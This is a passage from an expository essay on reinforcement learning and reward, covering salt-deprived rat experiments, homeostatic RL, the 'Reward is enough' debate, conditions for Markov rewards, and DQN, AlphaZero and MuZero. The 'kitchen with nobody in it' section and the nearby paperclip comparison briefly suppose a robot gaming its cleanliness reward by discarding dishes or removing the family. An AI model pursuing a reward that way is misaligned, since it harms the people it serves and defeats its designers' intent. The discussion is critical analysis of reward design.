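The salt experiment is also a harder test than devaluation. Adams and Dickinson's rats had learned to refuse the pellets before the test, so a planner could look up the new value in memory. The salt-deficient rats had no memory of salt tasting good. Animals often seem to need such a memory before they change a deliberate action. In a 1952 maze experiment, rats that had learned the way to water while thirsty kept going there when they were hungry instead, and ignored food elsewhere in the maze until they had eaten it while hungry. In some experiments, rats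 with a new appetite for salt also failed to work for it, though in another they pressed a salt-associated lever more. The instant change may therefore be more reliable in an animal's response to a cue than in its choice of actions.

### "Wanting" and "liking"

Kent Berridge, who ran the salt experiment with Mike Robinson, has long argued that reward has separable parts. "Wanting", or incentive salience, is the pull that a reward or its cue exerts on an animal. "Liking" is the pleasure of getting the reward. *Dissecting components of reward* (Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge, 2009) treats learning as a third part. Researchers measure wanting by how readily a rat approaches something or works for it. They measure liking by how the rat reacts to a taste. Rats stick out their tongues and lick their paws at pleasant tastes, and gape at disgusting ones.

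Much of the evidence comes from changing dopamine levels. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, Berridge and Terry Robinson (1998) combined a review with a new study of what remains of reward after dopamine depletion. They concluded that dopamine makes rewards attractive, but that neither pleasure nor learning about rewards depends on it. Raising dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation, makes a reward cue trigger more effort than the animal's learning would explain. In *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction*, Berridge and Robinson attribute wanting to large, robust brain systems that include dopamine, and liking to smaller, more fragile ones that don't depend on it. If they are right, someone can crave a drug intensely without enjoying it much.

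This view conflicts with the idea that dopamine mainly carries a prediction error for learning, though both could be true, since one signal could drive both learning and attraction.

The salt experiment separates wanting from learned value, but it doesn't separate wanting from liking, because more than 80% of the rats also showed signs of pleasure at the lever itself before they had tasted salt in their salt-deficient state. The experiment also doesn't settle the role of dopamine. In other rats, the lever and the salt deficiency together raised a marker of recent cell activity in the midbrain area where dopamine cells lie, but that marker doesn't measure dopamine release. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens had no effect on salt appetite. The evidence that dopamine responds to present needs is better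 for food. Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, found that after rats had eaten their fill, a food cue immediately triggered less dopamine release, without any new pairings of the cue with food.

### Planning with a need in mind

Dayan and Berridge offer the most direct reply from within RL: the rats used a model. In their account, reward depends on the body's state, m, as well as on the situation, s. A model-based learner remembers that salt follows the lever and can work out the value of that sequence afresh:

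V(lever, m) = r(lever, m) + γ r(salt, m)

If the lever itself gives no reward, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and salt is worth −1 to a normal rat but +1 to a salt-deficient one, the lever's value changes from −0.9 to +0.9 as soon as m changes. The rat needs no new experience of the lever.

But the planner needs a source for the +1, and these rats had never tasted salt while deficient. Dayan and Berridge compare planning to searching a tree of possible futures, and point out that the tree had no leaf for pleasant saltiness. Evolution presumably supplied that leaf. The planning need not be sophisticated, because rats can still revalue what they have learned about salt even with their cortex removed.

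An earlier formula from Berridge's group keeps the learned value fixed and adds a correction, log κ (kappa), for the body's current state. When the rat is in the same state as during learning, κ is 1 and the correction is 0. If κ rises to 7.4, the correction is about 2, and a learned value of −1 becomes +1. The formula describes the reversal but doesn't explain it. Dayan and Berridge point out that the correction has to apply to the salt lever but not the sugar lever, so the brain must still know which reward each cue predicts.

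In *Reward Bases*, Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024) showed that a model can reproduce the rats' behaviour without planning if it stores several values for each cue. The model uses the ordinary TD rule to learn separately how much salt, food or water to expect after a cue. It then weights each amount by the animal's present need and adds them up. If the lever predicts one unit of salt, a weight of −1 makes the lever repellent and a weight of +1 makes it attractive.

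That undercuts the claim that only a model-based learner could behave this way, although one could call a separate record for each type of reward a very small model. Millidge and colleagues still rely on something inborn, because they assume that rats have a hardwired channel for salt. The brain evidence is suggestive but limited. They reanalysed recordings of 19 dopamine cells from one monkey and found that 7 responded differently to cues for juice and for banana in a way that value alone did not explain.

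### Reward as the reduction of a need

Those replies take the effect of need on reward as given. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, try to derive it. They start from homeostasis, the body's tendency to keep variables such as temperature and salt level near a set point. Their "drive" measures how far the body is from all its set points:

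D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here hᵢ is the current level of one variable and hᵢ* is its set point. The sum runs over all the variables, and n and m are constants that shape the curve (this m is unrelated to the bodily state above). The reward for an outcome that changes the body by K is the resulting fall in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

In a simple example, salt is the only variable, its set point is 10, n is 4 and m is 2, so drive is the square of the distance from 10. A drink that adds 2 units of salt then has these effects:

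| Salt level before | Salt level after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| 9 | 11 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 12 |

The same drink is punishing for a rat in balance and rewarding for a deficient one. But a drink that added 10 units would take even the deficient rat too far, from 6 to 16, for a reward of −20. Theories that multiply the amount by the need predict that larger drinks are always more rewarding, so experiments could distinguish them from this formula. The formula also implies that one unmet need reduces the reward for meeting another. If the deficient rat is also 5 units short of water, the reward for the small salt drink drops from 12 to about 4.4.

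Keramati and Gutkin prove that, as long as an animal discounts future rewards, the policy that collects the most reward also keeps the animal's body closest to its set points over time. Without discounting, each rise in drive cancels a later fall, so total reward depends only on the start and end points and the animal has no reason to recover quickly.

The theory also explains how animals prepare for needs they don't yet have. In one experiment, animals received a distinctive cue each day, followed by an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days their temperature fell less and less. When the cue came without alcohol on the ninth day, their temperature rose above normal, so they had learned to warm themselves in advance. Keramati and Gutkin argue that incentive salience can't explain this, because the body is still in balance when the cue appears, so there is no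 bodily need that could amplify the cue's value.

But their reward formula alone doesn't explain the salt experiment. It gives the right reward once the rat tastes the salt, but until then a stored value for the lever would still be negative. They also describe a model-based version, which predicts the taste of an outcome and works out how much it would reduce drive in the body's present state. That version can explain the rats' behavior because it supplies the figure that the planner lacked. It still depends on inborn set points and on some way to judge a food's effect on the body from its taste. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that evolution set the constants in the formula, and that evolution or earlier learning linked tastes to their effects.

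### Networks that know what they need

An engineer can also feed the need into the network that estimates values. In *Neural Networks With Motivation* (2021), an agent moves around a grid with four rooms, one each for water, food, sleep and play. Each need grows by 1 at every step, up to a cap, and returns to 0 when the agent satisfies it. The reward for satisfying a need equals its current size. With a high cap, staying in one room earns an average of ½ per step, alternating between two rooms earns 1, and cycling through all four earns 10/3.

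Networks that received their needs as an input found the best strategy for each cap. The researchers then trained 41 networks in the same world without that input. Only one learned the full tour, and 13 did worse than an agent moving at random. So the input helps a great deal even when the world itself stays the same.

The rats faced a harder problem than these networks, which were trained with many levels of need. The rats had learned about the lever in only one bodily state. If a network were trained only while salt was bad, nothing in its training would determine how it should behave once salt became good. Making reward equal to need times amount would specify that behaviour, but the designer would then be supplying the rule for how salt's value depends on need.

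### Curiosity and inborn rewards

Some motivation has no obvious connection with bodily need. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar place before they eat, and will cross an electrified grid to reach a new one. Rhesus monkeys worked for hours at mechanical puzzles without any food reward. Psychologists call this motivation to do something for its own sake intrinsic motivation. Learning that exploration leads to food does not explain this well, because children explore too soon after birth to have learned it, and exploring stays attractive without further pairings with food, while learned rewards do not.

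Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, argues that RL can handle curiosity without a new learning algorithm. The designer adds a reward for novelty or surprise, and the agent learns to seek it as it would any other reward. Barto also cites simulations in which researchers searched for the reward function that gave learning agents the most evolutionary success across many environments. Rewarding exploration and play as well as food and other basics sometimes worked better than rewarding the basics alone, because what an animal learns by playing can help it survive and reproduce later.

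Curiosity is therefore a poor counterexample to RL, but it shows how much the reward function affects what an animal learns. A rat that finds novelty rewarding will learn different things from one that doesn't, even if both use the same algorithm.

### A gap or a division of labour?

RL explains how an agent can pursue a given reward, but by itself it does not explain where the reward function comes from or how it changes with the agent's needs. Barto says that the theory takes the reward signal as given, and he regards this as an advantage.

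The best case for Barto's view rests on how it defines the agent. In an animal, the RL agent is only the part that learns from reward. The system that produces the reward signal belongs to the agent's environment, even though it sits in the animal's own nervous system. Hunger and salt deficiency can therefore change the reward without any change to the theory of learning. Because the theory doesn't specify where reward comes from, the same algorithm can work with food, a game score or curiosity. The salt experiment fits this division quite well. The rats had to learn which lever meant salt, and salt deficiency did not attract them to the lever that predicted nothing. Several RL models reproduce the rats' behavior when given a suitable reward function.

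The strongest argument for calling this a gap is that the missing part is what needed explaining. The rats learned nothing about salt between avoiding the lever and nibbling it, so the change has to be explained by need. RL models can reproduce it because modellers built in the effect of need, and a modeller who can choose the reward function afterwards can fit almost anything. The division may also be less clear in the brain than in a diagram, since current needs seem to alter the dopamine response to a cue directly. Homeostatic RL partly answers the objection about choosing reward functions afterwards, because it ties reward to bodily variables that researchers can measure separately and makes predictions that could fail. But it explains little about curiosity, and Keramati and Gutkin have to add an extra term to explain why animals overeat very tasty food.

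A theory of learning can reasonably take rewards as given, much as economists can study how people satisfy their preferences without explaining where the preferences came from. But the argument for RL starts from the claim that its algorithms capture how animals learn what to pursue, which is too broad. The rats that learned where salt came from did not also have to learn that it was worth having when they were short of it.

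Copying an animal's learning algorithm is therefore only part of building a machine that learns. A rat gets its reward function from evolution, but a machine's designers have to provide one or find a process that will. This is easy in chess, where the rules determine who has won. It is much harder for a machine meant to do most of what people do, even leaving aside the question of who should set an advanced agent's reward.

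## The hypothesis that maximising reward is enough for intelligence

In *Reward is enough*, Silver and colleagues argue that almost any reward is sufficient for intelligence if the environment is rich enough, because an agent would have to become intelligent to collect much of it. One of their examples is an agent that receives a reward of 1 each time it picks up a round pebble. To collect many pebbles, it would have to recognise them, find its way to beaches and understand tides. To collect even more, it might have to persuade people to help, invent tools or build a company that collects pebbles.

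Their argument has five steps:

1. Intelligence is a flexible ability to achieve goals.
2. Rewards can represent a wide variety of goals.
3. In an environment as complex as the natural world, getting a lot of reward takes many different abilities.
4. So we can understand intelligence, and the abilities that go with it, as serving the maximisation of reward.
5. An agent that learns well enough by trial and error in such an environment would acquire those abilities in practice.

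Step 4 is the hypothesis itself. It concerns what intelligence is for, and it would hold even if evolution or an engineer had built in every ability. Step 5, which "Reward is enough" calls a conjecture, is the claim about RL as a method. Someone who thinks trial and error is far too slow could accept step 4 and reject step 5.

The examples of a squirrel and a kitchen robot support step 3. A squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger still has to tell good nuts from bad ones, handle them, plan where to bury them and remember where they are. It may also have to bluff about its hiding places so that other squirrels don't steal from them. A kitchen robot's reward is cleanliness, as judged by a person who looks in now and then. It needs to recognise and handle dirty dishes, follow conversation to predict messes, and encourage small children to make less mess.

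Silver and colleagues argue that a single goal also explains how abilities fit together. Mistaking a crocodile for a log is more dangerous for an animal that is about to swim, so what counts as good perception depends on what the animal is doing. Their main evidence from machines is AlphaZero, a program that learned many separate skills in Go when rewarded only for winning.

"Reward is enough" also argues that other methods would not be sufficient. Learning to predict observations doesn't teach an agent how to act. Copying others does, but only within the range of what they have already done. An agent is unlikely to learn how to build a nut harvester from a large record of squirrels collecting nuts.

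### Is the hypothesis circular?

Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, objects that the hypothesis is too vague to mean much and that the argument for it is circular. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and achieving goals means getting reward, then intelligence serves reward by definition. Roitblat compares this reasoning to that of a Molière character who says opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

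Silver and colleagues hypothesise that language would appear in an agent rewarded for something other than language, such as collecting food or pebbles. They accept that a designer can produce any behaviour by rewarding it directly, for example by rewarding an agent for grammatical sentences. The charge of circularity is too strong, because the hypothesis could be false. An agent rewarded for collecting pebbles might settle on a good way of searching beaches and never learn to talk.

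The charge of vagueness is harder to answer, because the paper doesn't specify how rich the environment or how capable the agent must be. Roitblat also points out that not every feature exists because it solved a problem. The triangular spaces between the arches of St Mark's in Venice exist because arches leave such spaces, and artists later decorated them. Some mental abilities may be by-products in the same way, and step 4 would then be wrong about them.

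Roitblat also objects that reward selects among the things an agent already does, so something else has to supply new behaviours. A mouse thrown into a cave will not learn to fly and navigate by sonar like a bat. AlphaZero's programmers gave it the rules, a way to represent the board and a method for searching through moves, so it could never have tried stacking the stones or throwing the board on the floor.

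This is true of elementary actions but much less true of behaviour. An agent that can only press 26 letter keys can produce about 141 trillion different ten-letter strings, and the difficulty is finding the few good ones. Silver and colleagues also allow for inborn knowledge and count an animal's body as part of its environment, so the mouse's lack of wings is not a failure of learning. But their reply turns a problem about candidates into one about search, which is a problem for step 5. Designers can shorten the search by building in structure, as AlphaZero's did, but then reward deserves less of the credit.

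### The comparison with behaviourism

Behaviourists in psychology held a similar hypothesis. They explained what people and animals do by their history of rewards and punishments, and in *Verbal Behavior* (1957) B. F. Skinner extended the explanation to language. Noam Chomsky attacked the book in a famous review two years later. In Roitblat's retelling, one of Chomsky's examples is a person who looks at a painting and says "Dutch". Skinner has to assume that some feature of the painting prompted the word because people had rewarded it in the presence of that feature before. If the person had said "hideous" or suggested lunch instead, Skinner would have assumed a different feature and a different past reward. This kind of account can explain any remark after someone has made it, but it can't predict what they will say.

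Silver and colleagues reply that RL differs from behaviourism because an RL agent can build and use an internal state. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, answers that even radical behaviourists never denied internal states, but only treated them as secondary to an organism's genes and history. Glukhov therefore sees RL as a form of behaviourism that uses better computing.

Internal state matters more than Glukhov allows. A model-based agent can choose an action that has never brought it a reward if its model predicts a good result, so past rewards for that action can't explain the choice. An RL theory with its algorithm and reward fixed in advance can also make a testable prediction, as the TD model did about blocking in rabbits. *Reward is enough* specifies neither an algorithm nor a particular reward, so Chomsky's complaint applies to it more than to RL in general.

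In Glukhov's example, the typical innovator can expect to gain almost nothing, or even to lose slightly, because most of the benefit goes to the rest of society. A defender of the hypothesis can reply that innovators also get an inner reward from following a calling. That may be true, but if nobody can measure this reward separately, the defender is inferring it from the behaviour it is supposed to explain, as Skinner did with the painting.

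### A kitchen with nobody in it

Glukhov also disputes step 3. A robot that maximised cleanliness might get rid of everything that makes a mess, including the dishes, the pets and the family. To prevent this, a designer has to impose rules from outside, because the robot can't learn the rule against killing by trial and error. The designer also has to check the rules again whenever the family gets a new pet.

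This objection to the hypothesis only partly succeeds, because a robot could need a great deal of intelligence to empty a house of people who wanted to stay, and the hypothesis is about ability, not good behaviour. But a robot could also keep the kitchen clean for a long time by throwing out all the dishes on its first morning, which would take very little perception, memory or tact. So maximising a reward requires intelligence only where the environment rules out easy ways of getting it, and in a home the designers and the family are the ones who rule them out.

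Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Scalar Reward is Not Enough*, add that the pebble collector closely resembles a well-known thought experiment in which an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips does so at everyone's expense. They argue that even if a single reward were enough to create general intelligence, it would not be enough to make that intelligence safe, and criticise Silver and colleagues for advocating a single-reward system without discussing safety.

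### One number for several goals

Vamplew and colleagues' main objection is to step 2. An animal has to balance hunger, thirst, pain and reproduction, and a single number can only represent some combination of them. Silver and colleagues had replied in advance that a reward can be a weighted sum of several goals. But weighted sums can miss good compromises. Suppose a taxi can take one of three routes:

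| Route | Safety | Speed | Weighted sum, with weight w on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10w |
| B | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − w) |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A passenger who judges a trip by its worse score would choose C. But for any weight, at least one of A and B has a weighted sum of 5 or more, so an agent that maximises that sum never chooses C.

A designer can avoid this by making the reward the lower of the two scores, so that C gets 4 and the other routes get nothing. But this formula fails when scores build up during a trip. If the first half of a trip scores 4 for safety and 0 for speed, and the second half scores the reverse, the totals are 4 and 4. The lower score in each half is 0, however, so rewards given after each half would add up to 0. To give the right reward, the system has to keep running totals.

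Separate rewards also let an agent change its priorities. An agent that learns about safety and speed separately can give speed more weight as soon as the passenger is in a hurry, much as the model that stored separate values for salt, food and water could reproduce the behaviour of the salt-deprived rats. Vamplew and colleagues accept that an agent with a single reward might develop separate internal signals, but think it more practical to build them in, so this part of the dispute is mostly about engineering.

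### Five conditions on preferences

Step 2 draws on an older and more general claim by Sutton, known as the reward hypothesis. It holds that we can think of any goal or purpose as maximising the expected total of a single reward signal. *Reward is enough* needs only the weaker claim that many goals work this way, but the full hypothesis matters to anyone who wants to tell a machine what to do.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, found the exact conditions under which it is true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles on histories. They ask when a Markov reward can represent those preferences. A Markov reward depends only on the latest step, as rewards in standard RL do. They prove that one exists if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

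| Condition | What it requires | A preference that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two prospects, the agent prefers one or finds them equally good | Having no view at all on how justice compares with mercy |
| Transitivity | An agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C | Preferring tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea |
| Independence | If A is better than B, then a chance of A, and otherwise C, is better than the same chance of B, and otherwise C | Preferring A to B, but reversing the choice once C might come instead |
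| Continuity | If A is better than B and B better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Refusing to accept any risk of death, however small, for an extra pound |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before A and before B multiplies the strength of the preference between them by γ | Preferring red to blue after one step, and blue to red after another |

The first four conditions come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. Together they guarantee a utility function, u, that assigns a number to every history and ranks gambles by their average utility. This is enough to define a reward, since the agent can receive, at each step, the change in the utility of its whole history. But calculating that reward may require remembering everything that has happened.

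The fifth condition removes the need for memory. Preferences between gambles reveal how strong a preference is: someone who prefers A to B exactly as much as C to D will be indifferent between a coin toss for A or D and a coin toss for B or C. The condition uses this to require that, for any first step t and any later history h,

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

where r(t) is the reward for the step and γ(t) is the discount factor, which here may vary from step to step. When two histories begin with the same step, r(t) cancels out of the comparison. The shared step can therefore weaken a preference between what follows, or erase it, but can never reverse it.

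Critics of the reward hypothesis can now say which condition they reject. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points to Completeness, because a single reward rules out goals that nobody can compare. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with a limit on an average can break Independence. Suppose a hospital wants a robot to make as many deliveries as possible while scratching the walls no more than once a day on average. Driving fast brings 10 deliveries and 2 scratches a day, while driving carefully brings 4 deliveries and no scratches. Fast driving breaks the limit, so the hospital prefers careful driving. Now suppose a daily coin toss keeps the robot parked on half of all days. Fast driving then averages 5 deliveries and 1 scratch, which is within the limit, while careful driving averages only 2 deliveries. The hospital now prefers fast driving, even though the parked days are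 the same in both cases.

Without the parked days, the hospital's best plan is to drive fast on a random half of days and carefully on the rest, for an average of 7 deliveries and 1 scratch a day. No reward can make this plan better than both fast and careful driving, because its value is the average of theirs. A fine of 3 per scratch makes fast and careful driving both worth 4 a day, but every mixture of the two is then also worth 4, so the agent has no reason to choose the mixture the hospital wants.

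Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that the goals of living things violate these conditions. They accept that having several needs is not itself a problem, because a formula such as Keramati and Gutkin's drive can combine them. But they think many needs act as limits, such as when an animal must find food while keeping risk within the limit for survival, and that such limits violate Independence. They also argue that evolution violates Completeness, because grass and grasshoppers can't be ranked on a single scale.

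Neither argument is quite convincing. A limit conflicts with Independence when it applies to an average or a probability, but an animal that overheats dies of its actual temperature, and a reward can handle that by penalising death heavily. Completeness concerns one agent's preferences, and a grasshopper can rank its own options even if nothing ranks grasshoppers against grass. Hamidi and Deacon make a stronger argument when they ask where rewards come from. Tracing rewards to bodily set points, and set points to evolution, still leaves evolution to explain, because it needs something that already maintains and copies itself.

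### Two rooms and two cloths

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) had earlier studied whether a reward can express a desired behaviour. In the simplest version of the problem, a designer names a set of acceptable policies and looks for a Markov reward that makes all of them better than every other policy. The researchers proved that for some sets no such reward exists.

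A small case is enough to see why. A cleaning robot visits a kitchen and a hall in turn, whatever it does, and in each room it uses either a blue cloth or a red one. For hygiene, its owner wants it to use different cloths in the two rooms but doesn't mind which goes where. The robot's state records only which room it is in. Since its choices don't affect where it goes next, the value of a policy is the sum of what it earns in the kitchen and what it earns in the hall. Let K(blue) be the total discounted reward from always using the blue cloth in the kitchen, and so on:

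| Kitchen | Hall | Acceptable? | Value | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | Red | Yes | K(blue) + H(red) | 3 + 5 = 8 |
| Red | Blue | Yes | K(red) + H(blue) | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Blue | Blue | No | K(blue) + H(blue) | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| Red | Red | No | K(red) + H(red) | 1 + 5 = 6 |

The rewards for the two acceptable policies add up to K(blue) + K(red) + H(blue) + H(red), and so do the rewards for the two unacceptable ones. In the example, both totals are 11. If each acceptable policy earned more than each unacceptable one, the acceptable pair would have a higher total, so no choice of rewards can work. In their appendix, Abel and colleagues show that the task is still impossible to express when the robot's actions affect where it goes, whatever the discount factor.

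The owner's preferences violate Bowling and colleagues' fifth condition. The owner prefers a red cloth in the hall if the kitchen cloth was blue, but a blue one if it was red, so the first step reverses a preference about the second.

Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies in small worlds, usually with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no suitable reward. Fewer sets had a suitable reward when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. An efficient algorithm can find a suitable reward or determine that none exists. But a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments and still have no single reward that works in both, so a designer may need to know in advance which environment the agent will be in.

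*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) identifies other tasks that no Markov reward can express, including some that depend on what the agent could have done, such as always being able to return to the start.

Adding the last cloth used to the cleaning robot's state easily solves its problem. The reward can then be 1 for changing cloths between rooms and 0 for keeping the same one. A robot that starts with blue in the kitchen uses red in the hall, then blue in the kitchen again, while one that starts with red does the opposite. Both earn 1 on every visit after the first, and a robot that never changes cloths earns nothing. Bowling and colleagues credit *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) with showing that constructing a new state this way resolves the counterexample.

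Memory also helps with some goals that involve risk. Suppose an agent first receives 0 or 1, with equal probability, and then chooses whether to add 0 or 1. Always adding 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Adding the opposite of the first result always gives a total of 1. Someone who subtracts more than twice the variance from the mean prefers the second policy, but the agent can follow it only if it remembers the first result.

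The impossibility result therefore applies to a reward and a state taken together. Abel and colleagues' *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)* suggests treating the lack of a suitable reward for a task as a warning that the state may be leaving out something the agent needs. *Rewarding Behaviors* describes a method that works out automatically what to add. The designer writes the reward as a logical rule about the past, and an algorithm extends the state to track whatever the rule mentions.

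However, remembering the last cloth roughly doubles the number of states, and remembering the last 20 multiplies it by about a million. Somebody also has to decide what is worth remembering. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, point out that this depends on the goal. A person crossing a busy road needs to notice the pedestrian signal, while a person hailing a taxi needs to notice which cars are free. They propose that an agent's goal and its representation of the world develop together, which would mean that a designer can't always define the state first and add the reward later.

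### What an agent can learn from a reward

A reward can express a goal perfectly and still be almost useless for learning. For example, a lock might have 20 switches, each up or down, with a reward of 1 only when all of them are right. An agent that tries settings at random will need about a million attempts, on average, to get its first reward. Until then every attempt earns 0, and the agent learns nothing about which switches are wrong. If the reward is 0.05 for each correct switch, the best setting is the same, but the agent can flip one switch at a time, see whether the reward rises, and finish in about 20 attempts.

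The second reward is easier to learn from because it contains more of the answer. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) describes the extreme case, in which the reward is 1 whenever the agent does what a chosen policy would do and −1 otherwise. This can express any fixed policy that needs no memory, but the designer has to know the right action in every state, which leaves little to learn. Abel and colleagues saw a milder version in a small grid with a goal and a fire. A learning agent quickly found one of two very cautious policies when its reward had been computed from those policies. They note that this was to be expected, given how much knowledge the reward contained.

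Extra rewards meant as hints can also lead an agent to the wrong behaviour. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) gives the example of a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and, to stay motivated, aims to beat the previous day's time. If the runner is rewarded for improving but not penalised for getting slower, the best policy is to slow down and improve again forever. The extra reward is safe if the penalty for getting slower equals the reward for regaining the lost speed.

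The results about what rewards can express do not show whether an agent would learn. Abel and colleagues deliberately left the learning process out of their analysis. Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee about how much experience their agent would need, and they concede that learning will fail in some artificial environments. They answer the worry about sparse rewards by noting that an agent can also learn from its own predictions, a model of the world and the behaviour of others. That is a good answer, but it changes the meaning of "enough", because reward may be enough to define the goal while most of the information needed to reach it comes from other sources.

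Perhaps only a very intelligent agent could maximise a reward for collecting pebbles. But an agent that started by moving at random would at best find a few pebbles on the nearest beach, and it could not learn from those few rewards that founding a company would get it more.

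## Game-playing programs from Atari to MuZero

In many video games, even an agent that moves at random will score a few points. In 2013 DeepMind, a London AI laboratory that Google bought the next year, began building a series of programs that learned from such scores, and later from only wins and losses.

### Atari from the screen

The first was DQN, short for deep Q-network. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced the method, and in 2015 DeepMind published results on 49 games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the 1970s. DQN's only inputs are the pixels and the score. Its network takes in the latest screens and outputs a value for each joystick action, which estimates the points to come if the agent takes it. After each step, Q-learning moves the value of the action just taken towards

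r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

which is the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action available next. DQN acts completely at random at first and later takes a random action one time in ten.

Successive screens are almost identical, so a network that trained on them in order would keep adjusting to whatever it had just seen. DQN instead stores its experience and trains on random samples of it. Without this "experience replay", according to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, performance deteriorated severely. DQN also computes its training targets with an older copy of the network, because otherwise each adjustment to the network would also shift the targets.

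To compare games, researchers use a human-normalised score:

(agent's score − random play's score) / (human tester's score − random play's score)

On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the level of a professional games tester, DQN scored above 0.75 in more than half of the games. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, it learned to dig a tunnel at one side so that the ball would destroy the wall from behind.

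DQN trained on 200 million frames of each game, or about 38 days of continuous play at 60 frames a second. The human tester had practised each game for about two hours.

### Search as the teacher

Go is harder because the only reward comes at the end of the game. The version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 had first learned to predict the moves of human experts. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which began with random moves and learned only by playing itself. Self-play makes a rare reward useful because one side wins even when both play randomly, whereas a beginner who plays only experts loses every game and learns little.

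AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). One cycle of its training works like this:

1. The network takes in the position and outputs a probability for each move and a value between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win).
2. The program runs 800 simulations from that position. Each one follows promising moves through a tree of possible continuations, using the rules to work out each new position, until it reaches one that is not yet in the tree. The network evaluates the new position, and the program averages the result into the value of every move that led there.
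3. The program plays a move, usually one that the simulations tried often.
4. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends. The rules then give the result, z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
5. For each position in the game, the program adjusts the network so that its probabilities come closer to the proportions in which the search tried the moves, and its value closer to z.
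6. The improved network plays the next games.

In step 2, the search favors moves with a high score, which is the move's average value so far plus a bonus roughly proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it. A move with a probability of 0.6 that the search has tried five times gets a bonus of 0.1. An untried move with a probability of 0.3 gets a bonus of 0.3, so the search will probably try it next.

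Suppose the network gives moves A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but B turns out better than it looked, and the 800 simulations try the moves 200, 560 and 40 times. The new targets are 0.25, 0.7 and 0.05. The training error, leaving out a small penalty on large weights, is

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where v is the network's value, p its probabilities and π the targets from the search. If v was 0.1 and the player went on to win, the first part is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. The second is about 1.09, and would fall to 0.75 if the network's probabilities matched the targets exactly.

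Much of this training is copying, with the program's own search as the expert. The search plays better than the network that guides it, so copying it improves the network, which then guides a better search. Only the game results tie the network's value estimates to winning. Search also makes the trained program much stronger. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games, AlphaGo Zero's best network was rated 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it.

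After three days of training on 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master. AlphaGo Master had used human data and had won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals.

AlphaZero did as well in other games. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports that it won 155 of 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, a champion program, lost 6 and drew the rest. It won 91.2% of its games against the shogi champion Elmo, and 61% at Go against a version of AlphaGo Zero. It examined about 60,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million.

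A comparison in the AlphaGo Zero study provides the best evidence that human examples were unnecessary. The researchers trained an identical network to predict human experts' moves. It predicted them better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered many standard corner sequences and later favored some that professionals had not known. RL can therefore go beyond what humans have discovered, at least where a program can test its choices by playing them out.

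### Planning in a learned model

AlphaZero needed a game's exact rules for its search. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which learns a model to use in place of the rules. One part of its network turns the board or the recent screens into a "hidden state", a large set of numbers. A second part takes a hidden state and an imagined action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. A third estimates move probabilities and a value from any hidden state. MuZero can then search as AlphaZero does, but through hidden states instead of real positions.

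MuZero trains its model by running it through five consecutive actions from a stored game. It compares the model's predictions with the rewards received, the moves the search favoured and the eventual return. The hidden state does not have to resemble the board or the screen, so the model can ignore anything that does not affect play, such as the colour of a wall.

This saves effort but probably makes the model less useful for other goals. The salt-deprived rats could change their behaviour overnight because they had remembered that a lever meant salt, even while they had no use for it. If a model is trained to learn only what matters for one reward, nothing in the training makes it keep such facts.

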